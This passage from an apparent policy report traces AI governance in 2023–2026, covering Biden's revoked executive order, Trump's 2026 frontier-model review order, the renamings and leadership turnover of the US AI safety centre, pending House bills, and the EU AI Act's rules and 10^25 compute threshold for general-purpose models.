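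The US institute, which Commerce announced alongside the order, also survived under other names. "Simply undone" is thus accurate for the advisory board and for the duty on private companies, which was the most important part for people worried about catastrophic risks, but not for most of the order's instructions to federal agencies. All these parts began in the same executive order, so its legal form alone cannot explain why they fared so differently.

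### Government review of new models returns in 2026

Sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump brought part of it back in another form by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

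Trump had nearly signed an earlier version on 21 May. Fortune (2026) reported that he cancelled the event because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Several companies had planned to send executives. He signed the revised order twelve days later without a ceremony. He could change course this quickly because an executive order does not need a legislature's approval.

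The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks resemble those in Biden's order. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls the change fundamental and describes Biden's earlier approach as voluntary too. That description of Biden's approach is only partly right, because the reports under the Defense Production Act were compulsory.

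Trump's scheme is formally weaker than Biden's because developers may decline to take part, and narrower because its tests cover cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control. But developers that take part hand over the model itself, while Biden asked only for the company's own account of it. Trump's threshold is also based on what a model can do, which avoids some of the problems with counting operations, although outsiders cannot check the threshold because it is classified.

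The scheme may also not be truly voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that it is voluntary "in name only". The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and a company that knows this may not feel free to refuse. The government reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still secret in mid-October. This left unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. The UK institute had run into the question of sharing in September.

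### Whether Biden should have waited for Congress

Biden justified the order as urgent, writing that the "rapid speed" of AI's progress compelled the country to lead "in this moment". His administration also wanted legislation, but Congress passed no law on the safety of advanced models before he left office, so a revocable order was arguably the only realistic option. In its 448 days in force, the order led to company reports, a set of safeguards for federal agencies and a research service. The safeguards and the research service still exist in some form.

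Acting without Congress made Biden's order weaker as well as easier to revoke. The next president can undo an executive order by signing another, as happened three times with the notices about union membership. An executive order can also use only the powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president. Just Security, a law and policy journal, wrote of Trump's 2026 order that, without existing statutory authority or a new law, courts would quickly block any attempt to make companies get a licence. Biden found an old statute that plausibly let him demand information, but a power to stop a dangerous release would have been much harder to find.

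These drawbacks would count decisively against the order if it had taken the place of a statute, for instance by making Congress think the problem was under control, but there is little sign that it did. The order was revoked in January 2025, and in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still listing mandatory testing before release as something Congress might consider.

A better criticism is that the administration was slow to use the time the order gave it. It wrote the order in 101 days, then took more than three times as long to propose the rule meant to outlast it. If the rule had been final by the spring of 2024, Trump's officials would have needed a new rulemaking to repeal it, with public comments and possible lawsuits. A rule finalized in Biden's last months would have been less secure, because Congress can strike down recent regulations by simple majorities in both chambers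 if the president agrees.

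## The US AI Safety Institute and its two renamings

The US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed his executive order, to help with the work the order had given the department. The institute stayed open after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order had not mentioned an institute, and Congress had not passed a law to create one, so its existence depended on the department alone. This made it easy for officials to set up and for their successors to change. By November 2026 the organisation was on its third name, had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its evaluations of AI models.

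### A small institute inside a standards agency

The Commerce Department announced the US institute on 1 November 2023, while Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, was attending the Bletchley Park summit, and a day before Sunak launched the British institute. Commerce put the new body in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency best known for measurement science and voluntary technical standards. According to the department's text in WKGC's *US establishes AI Safety Institute to lead efforts on trustworthy AI* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists reducing algorithmic discrimination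 and developing AI that protects privacy.

The date the institute was founded is unclear. In early February 2024 Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, until then an economic adviser at the White House, as its first director, and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* says in its opening sentence that the institute "will be established" at NIST, and two sentences later that it "was established" there.

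The launch of the institute's consortium is a clearer starting point. The consortium brought together companies, academics, civil society groups and government bodies to work on methods of testing AI. NIST (2023) called it a "core element" of the institute and invited outside organisations to join the day after the institute was first announced. NIST (2024) dates the consortium's launch to 8 February 2024, which makes the founding interval 99 days from the first announcement. Bruce Reed, a White House deputy chief of staff, explained the hurry by saying "we have to move fast" to keep pace with AI (Mission Critical, *White House announces consortium dedicated to AI safety*).

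The institute never had much money. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, Roll Call reported. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) also puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading developers are American.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the institute examine their major new models before and after release. The institute could not demand access, so without these agreements it would have seen new models no earlier than the public did. In February 2025, a few weeks into Trump's second term, the institute announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems.

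### June 2025: from safety to standards and innovation

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Commerce Department called the centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its statement. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

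This charge was odd because the institute had never regulated anyone. Its guidelines were voluntary, and it tested unreleased models only when their developers agreed. Lutnick may have been thinking of how voluntary federal standards can become requirements once government buyers or courts start to treat them as normal practice, but he did not cite a case where that had happened.

Much of the work carried over. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* describes a centre that would remain part of NIST and continue to write guidance, test systems and make voluntary agreements with developers, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Algorithmic discrimination, privacy and the authentication of AI-generated content were all part of the 2023 remit but are missing from that description. The absence of authentication is surprising because in March 2024 Kelly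 had made a priority of watermarking, which marks content so that people can tell it came from an AI system.

Lutnick added two tasks. The centre would be the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research, and it would represent the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece that Harvard's Kennedy School excerpted, thought the new name marked a real change in national priorities, from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to putting innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He took the focus on security flaws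 and model evaluation as evidence that the administration understood that "innovation and security must go hand in hand" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

Carson's group wanted Congress to give the centre more resources and authority, so it had a reason to stress continuity that both parties could support. He was still largely right about the testing. Commerce kept the team in the same agency, working on weapons and cyberattacks, the risks that most concerned the institute's original supporters. The partnership with Scale also continued.

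Carvao has the better argument about what the testing is for, and the institute's international work is the clearest evidence. In 2023 the Commerce Department wanted the institute to "align and coordinate" with similar bodies in allied countries, beginning with Britain's. In 2025 Lutnick wanted it to argue against those countries' rules when they burdened American companies. An institute that also lobbies for the companies it tests will find it harder to persuade other countries that its results are impartial. When British ministers recast their own institute, they did not ask it to promote British companies.

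The June 2025 change was therefore a recasting. Commerce announced no cut in money or staff.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to run the centre, but he was out within days. The trade publication MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Commerce gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), saying that Burns was still in the hiring process when the department decided "to move in a different direction".

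The Post's version fits the politics of that spring. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk, although the National Security Agency was reportedly using its newest model. Whichever version is correct, the department could legally drop him, because the director has no fixed term and does not need the Senate's approval. If the Post is right, the episode makes the job harder to fill well, because many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models learned to do so at the few companies that build them.

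His replacement was Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary", but in April the department had presented him simply as the next director, with the "scientific leadership" the job required. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become head of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in early November, and other staff had also left.

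The consortium also lost the word "safety" from its name in 2026. More seriously, the centre stopped releasing its reports on how particular AI systems performed in safety tests. By August members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had meanwhile urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Publication matters more for this centre than for most agencies because it cannot set binding standards. ABC News compares it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, releases the data and sets national standards for vehicles. If the AI centre keeps its findings private, only officials and the developer learn about a problem, and the developer may do nothing. Nobody in the administration has publicly explained the halt. It could reflect political pressure, or the centre, which is small and keeps losing its leaders,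 might have fallen behind with its reports.

### "Super intelligence" and the third name

Trump told technology executives at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026 that his government would be "officially renaming" artificial intelligence because he thought "artificial" was the wrong word (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). He then issued an executive order requiring the whole executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. AI researchers normally reserve that term for systems that would far exceed people at almost every mental task. Some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate for present systems (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

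By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The abbreviation gained an S, and the full name no longer contained "AI". This change is much weaker evidence about the government's intentions than the one in June 2025, because it followed from new terminology for every department and came without a new list of tasks. It counts as only one of the five kinds of reversal, a change of name.

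That autumn, the White House unveiled a voluntary accord with AI companies together with the order, and the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump wanted the companies to do "tremendous self-policing". The centre is an obvious candidate to check whether they do, since it already tests their models, but by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord.

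On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force is supposed to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It coordinates policy and does not replace the centre as a tester, but it adds a powerful official with an interest in the centre's findings.

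Eight days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that the White House planned to take more direct control of the centre's leadership. The Information's source, a White House official, said three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns lost the job, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. The White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce.

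### Test methods without test results

The centre continued its technical work under its third name. On 28 October Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first test from its partnership with the centre. The government chose the subject. Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon.

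FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 advanced models on the benchmark. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

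These findings are useful, but Scale published them, and a company that works for AI developers and government agencies is a poor substitute for a public tester. The centre's own main publication that autumn was NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft from 24 November that is open for public comment until 22 February. ("SI" is the government's new abbreviation for AI.) Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what they already know. To measure it, researchers might give two groups of beginners the same difficult task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results.

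A guidance document explains how to run such a comparison well, which helps readers judge whether a study of uplift is sound. It does not show whether a model now on sale would help an amateur make a poison, which is the kind of result an evaluation report gives. The November draft shows that the centre can still publish research, but it does not fill the gap that members of Congress asked about in August.

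### The centre's distance from the White House

ABC News reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Together with the October story, this makes a change in the centre's reporting line fairly likely, though the administration has not announced one.

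Critics fear that political appointees will shape judgements on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that they might soften or hold back findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, said she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Others think being closer to the president would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

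The centre had little formal independence. It is part of an agency inside a department run by a cabinet member, and its first director came straight from the White House. It was protected by NIST's habits, such as internal review of what its scientists publish, and by its physical and organisational distance from people trying to win elections. Moving its senior officials would weaken both protections without changing any law. It would also take three experienced people away from a small organisation that has already lost several.

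There is less evidence of the promised benefits. The Information reported that two White House officials had been helping to manage the centre since about April. In the following months, the centre lost a director and stopped publishing its evaluations, and its funding stayed at $10 million a year. Presidents can request more money, but Congress has to provide it, and Congress was already considering an increase before the October report. Closeness to the White House may have given the centre more influence over policy, since it has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. That framework was still secret in October, so outsiders cannot tell how large the role is.

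No one has identified a finding that the White House changed or suppressed, but critics fear that the new arrangement makes such interference possible. Their fear is reasonable because the centre's reports have already stopped appearing, so the public would have no way to tell if they also became more favourable to the companies.

### What a statute would fix

The centre still "lacks a formal authorization from Congress", according to FedScoop, but several bills would provide one. The most advanced is H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the bill on the research resource, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with four colleagues, one of them a Democrat. A week later the House science committee approved it by 29 votes to 0.

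The version before the House Science Committee, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST within 60 days and appoint a qualified director within three months. The centre would measure risks to national and economic security, evaluate American and foreign AI systems, and help develop voluntary standards. It could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. It could also work with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries the law treats as adversaries.

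That would write into law the centre's name, duties and place within NIST, which Commerce has so far decided alone. Officials would then need a new law to abolish it. The commerce secretary would have to report the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps to Congress every year. Its director would have a right to take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This is a sensible answer to the argument for closeness, because the centre could advise the White House while staying under NIST.

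Most of what went wrong in 2026 could still happen under the bill. It gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so Commerce could remove a future director as quickly as it removed Burns. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and the centre would need a company's consent to release information the company supplied. Developers would still decide whether to submit their models. The bill also denies the centre any regulatory power, and no level of government could use information a company shares with the centre to regulate the related activity.

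The protection would be temporary too. The whole section would expire five years after enactment, so supporters would have to find a majority again in the early 2030s. (The drafting shows some haste of its own. The main text uses the new name, but a line at the end that updates the table of contents still has "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".)

Funding was the most contested part of the bill in committee. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the present figure, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money in separate laws. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed removing the limit on technical experts, but withdrew that amendment too. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured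 more money but did not want to endanger the bill. According to the House Science Committee, members added a requirement to develop standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Valerie Foushee, the Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew an amendment on child safety.

The bills describe the centre's purpose differently. H.R. 9363 concentrates on security. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, still lists "safety" alongside reliability, robustness, resilience and security, according to the text on the legislative database BillSponsor.

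On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also released a 269-page draft of a much broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, for comment before introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would write the centre into law with $100 million a year for three years. It would also override some state AI laws for three years, as the title of Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) indicates.

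This draft would give the centre far more power than it has ever had. The largest developers would have to hire outside auditors to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate. The centre would certify the auditors and receive their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would remain a testing body, but companies' dealings with it would no longer be entirely voluntary.

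On 23 July Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the rules for advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as "drawn from the broader Great American AI Act". The bill would set national requirements for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

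| Proposal | Main effect | Latest stage reported by mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Puts the centre in statute for five years, with $20 million a year authorised | Approved by the House science committee, 29–0 |
| Great American AI Act | Puts the centre in statute with $100 million a year and lets it certify auditors | Draft for public comment |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Requires audits, incident reports and risk assessments from developers | Introduced and awaiting committee action |

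The FRONTIER Act went first to the House energy and commerce committee, with the science committee to consider the parts in its area, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee vote in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

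H.R. 9363 had more support than most bills get, but it did not quickly reach a full House vote. As of 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

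## How rules for general-purpose AI models were added late to the EU AI Act

The EU put rules for the most advanced AI models into a statute, which neither the British Parliament nor the US Congress had done by late 2026. The AI Act as a whole took more than three years to get from the European Commission's proposal to its entry into force on 1 August 2024, but negotiators added the chapter on general-purpose AI models late in that process. In the last days before the deal, they changed the chapter's best-known number, a threshold for the computing power used in training, by a factor of ten.

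### A law about uses of AI

In April 2021 the Commission proposed to regulate AI according to its use. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) lists the proposal's levels of risk as unacceptable, high and limited. The EU would ban unacceptable uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their general behaviour, and put strict conditions on high-risk ones, such as ranking job applicants. For limited-risk uses, such as ordinary chatbots, companies would mainly have to tell people they were dealing with a machine.

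This risk-based design works when the developer knows how a system will be used. A company that builds a program to rank job applicants can test it for the errors that matter in hiring. A large language model has no fixed use. One customer may build it into a hiring tool and another into a homework helper. As Mondaq's *EU AI regulation* points out, nobody can assign such a model to one level of risk.

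The 2021 design also put most of the responsibility on whoever provided the finished system, according to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank. A small firm that turned someone else's model into a hiring tool would have been responsible for the tool, even if it could not change the model and knew little about how the developer had trained it.

### The Council's text and Parliament's text

The Council was the first to try to fix this. It adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its text is very unlikely to have been a response to the chatbot. CERRE traces the separate rules for models to the arrival of systems like ChatGPT during the negotiations. This is true of the rules that became law, but ministers were already worried about AI without a fixed purpose before ChatGPT came out.

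The Council's new Article 4b covered general-purpose AI systems that might end up in high-risk uses, but it did not apply the high-risk rules to them directly. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the Commission would first assess the likely effects in detail, then specify how those rules should apply in an implementing act (a detailed follow-up rule). BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, still objected that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

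Parliament went further in June 2023. Its Article 28b covered foundation models themselves, before anyone had built them into a product, and set the requirements in the law instead of leaving them to the Commission. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish presidency wrote for the negotiations, compares the two approaches. It concludes that they dealt with different points in the chain from model to product but seemed to respond to the same concerns.

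### The objections of France, Germany and Italy

By autumn 2023 Parliament and the Spanish presidency were working on a tiered compromise, with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), developers would have had to let testers attack these models before release and let outsiders audit them afterwards.

The talks stalled on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy strongly opposed Parliament's approach, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*. Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act. Companies would publish data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and could face sanctions only after repeated breaches. A European body would draw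 up guidelines.

Verfassungsblog attributes the change of position to pressure from the German developer Aleph Alpha and the French developer Mistral. In the paper, the three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, which was the principle behind the Commission's 2021 proposal. But this argument fails for dangers that come from the model itself. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, every product built on it may have that ability, and the developer is in the best position to discover and address it.

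The Commission then proposed a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing (2023). Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had already mentioned the option of leaving the matter to a future AI body and to implementing acts, but said that delegating it was "not the desired scenario".

### A tenfold change in eight days

The rules were still changing at the end of the negotiations. The Spanish presidency's note of 28 November presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order four weeks earlier. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft of 6 December, lowered the threshold to 10^25.

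| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Draft of 6 December 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | Creates a presumption of large market impact | Gone from the main article | Number of users is one factor in designating a model |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk | Only models with systemic risk |
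| Changing the threshold | Commission may, with a committee of member states | Commission may, by delegated act | Commission must when necessary, by delegated act |
| Following a code of practice | Creates a presumption of compliance once the Commission approves the code | Helps to show compliance | Helps to show compliance |

The Commission writes a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The presidency preferred implementing acts because they give member states more say, but it expected to have to give way to Parliament in some cases. The same negotiations therefore produced both the threshold and the easy procedure for changing it.

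Neither draft shows how its threshold was derived. The lower one was most likely chosen because a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no model then on the market. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, and Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, used GPT-4 as his example when he announced the deal.

The final round of talks lasted 37 hours and ended on 8 December 2023, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023). The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act* calls the length of the round, spread over three days, unprecedented. *EU reaches deal on the AI Act*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, compares the deal with Parliament's June text and classes the tiers for foundation models as new in the final stage. After the Commission's press conference the following Monday, Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine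 whether to comply with strictest AI Act* called it "completely unclear" who would fall under the stricter rules. Member states approved the technical text on 2 February 2024, according to *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act* (Kroet, 2024).

How long the rules took to create therefore depends on what one counts. Just under 20 months passed between the Council's text of December 2022 and entry into force, far longer than it took to found either national institute. The tier based on computing power took a few weeks in late 2023.

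France, Germany and Italy failed to keep binding duties for models out of the Act. They did get a code as the usual way to meet those duties, most of which now apply only to the largest models.

### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their products, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

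Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, test them by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

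The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as it stood in July 2026, places a model in the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as the size of its training data, its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

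A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite its size, as Pinsent Masons notes.

#### A model just above the line

Engineers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and then by six. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

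Consider a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^25

This model is 2 per cent above the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, its calculated training compute would be 9.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, and it would appear to be just below the threshold.

The model trained on 16 trillion tokens might still exceed the threshold, because the Act counts "cumulative" computation. According to a recital, a passage that explains the law's purpose, this includes all activities meant to improve the model before deployment. Developers usually train a model further after the main stage, for instance to make it reason better. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for which this later training took about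 20 per cent of the compute. If the same were true of the model trained on 16 trillion tokens, its total would be 1.2 × 10^25, and its provider would have to notify the Commission.

An inspector can check the estimate against the hardware. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 30 days to do 1.02 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues recommend that companies report both calculations, since a large gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false statement. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, which keeps most small companies out of the stricter tier for now.

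### The AI Office and the code of practice

The legislators left much of the detail to an office that did not yet exist. On 24 January 2024, 47 days after the deal, the Commission set up the European AI Office by its own decision. The Spanish presidency had predicted that the office would be the first body in the world with the power to enforce rules on general-purpose models.

In the annotated text of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The powers to demand information and impose fines are therefore set in law, and only the EU's legislators can remove them. The office itself is less secure, because the Commission decides how to organise its own departments. It could give the work to another department or leave the office short of staff without breaking the Act's rules for models. The UK institute, by contrast,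 has a strong team but no legal powers.

The office's main early task was the code of practice, which tells companies how to meet their duties. The draft of 6 December 2023 called for codes nine months before the rules applied, but the final Act cut this to three months, with a deadline of 2 May 2025. The code missed that deadline and appeared on 10 July 2025, 23 days before companies' duties began.

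Independent experts led the drafting of the code's chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it promise to write a framework for managing severe risks, send it to the AI Office, and keep it up to date. Before releasing a model, they must identify the risks, analyse each one, and decide whether it is acceptable under criteria they set in advance. If a risk is not acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again. They also run lighter tests at set points during development.

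By early August 2025 most of the leading Western developers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. So had Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies that Verfassungsblog had linked to the revolt of 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses still has to meet the Act's duties and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

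Only official European standards can create a legal presumption that a company complies, so signing the code does not establish compliance. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models. The presidency's draft of November 2023 would have let an approved code create that presumption.

The experts who led the drafting were worried about the office's capacity. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and told the Commission to learn from the UK institute's quick hiring and higher pay. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a year later.

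### Whether haste produced an arbitrary threshold

The threshold looks arbitrary because it changed by a factor of ten in eight days with no published reasoning, though any single number would be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is. Computing power still has advantages as a measure. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate it before training starts, that outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and that it has tended to rise with both capability and cost. They consider it the best proxy available before a model is deployed.

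The more serious fault is that a fixed threshold of 10^25 does not fit the definition of "high-impact capabilities". The term means the capabilities of the most advanced models, which improve every year. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs become 16 to 25 times bigger in two years, and a model that was at the frontier when legislators made their deal is soon far behind.

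The safety chapter's drafters wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. If that happens, the AI Office could spend its limited time on models that nobody considers especially dangerous.

The threshold can also miss models that matter. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power. Some newer models also do much of their computation while answering a question, and this does not count as training.

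*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission can designate ESM3, a biology model, as posing systemic risk. The model would need individual designation because its developers used about 10^24 operations to train it, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Biden's order had a separate, much lower threshold for biology models, but the EU does not.

Slower drafting probably would not have prevented these problems. Models that reason at length before answering became prominent only after the deal, and Erben and colleagues admit they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Another six months of talks might have produced a better explanation of the number, but the number would still have become outdated.

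### Whether the duties are too vague

Haste better explains some of the wording. In the draft of 6 December, a systemic risk had to involve both a significant impact on the market through a model's wide reach "and" foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or safety. The final Act changed "and" to "or", so read literally, wide reach can be enough without any foreseeable harm, which is an odd meaning for "risk". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, a legal analysis from 2025, also calls it confusing that the Act defines systemic risk separately from the article that classifies models. It concludes that the stricter duties should apply only if a model has high-impact capabilities and also poses a systemic risk in the defined sense.

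The scope of the rules is also uncertain. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may cover models they use only internally. This matters because the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell.

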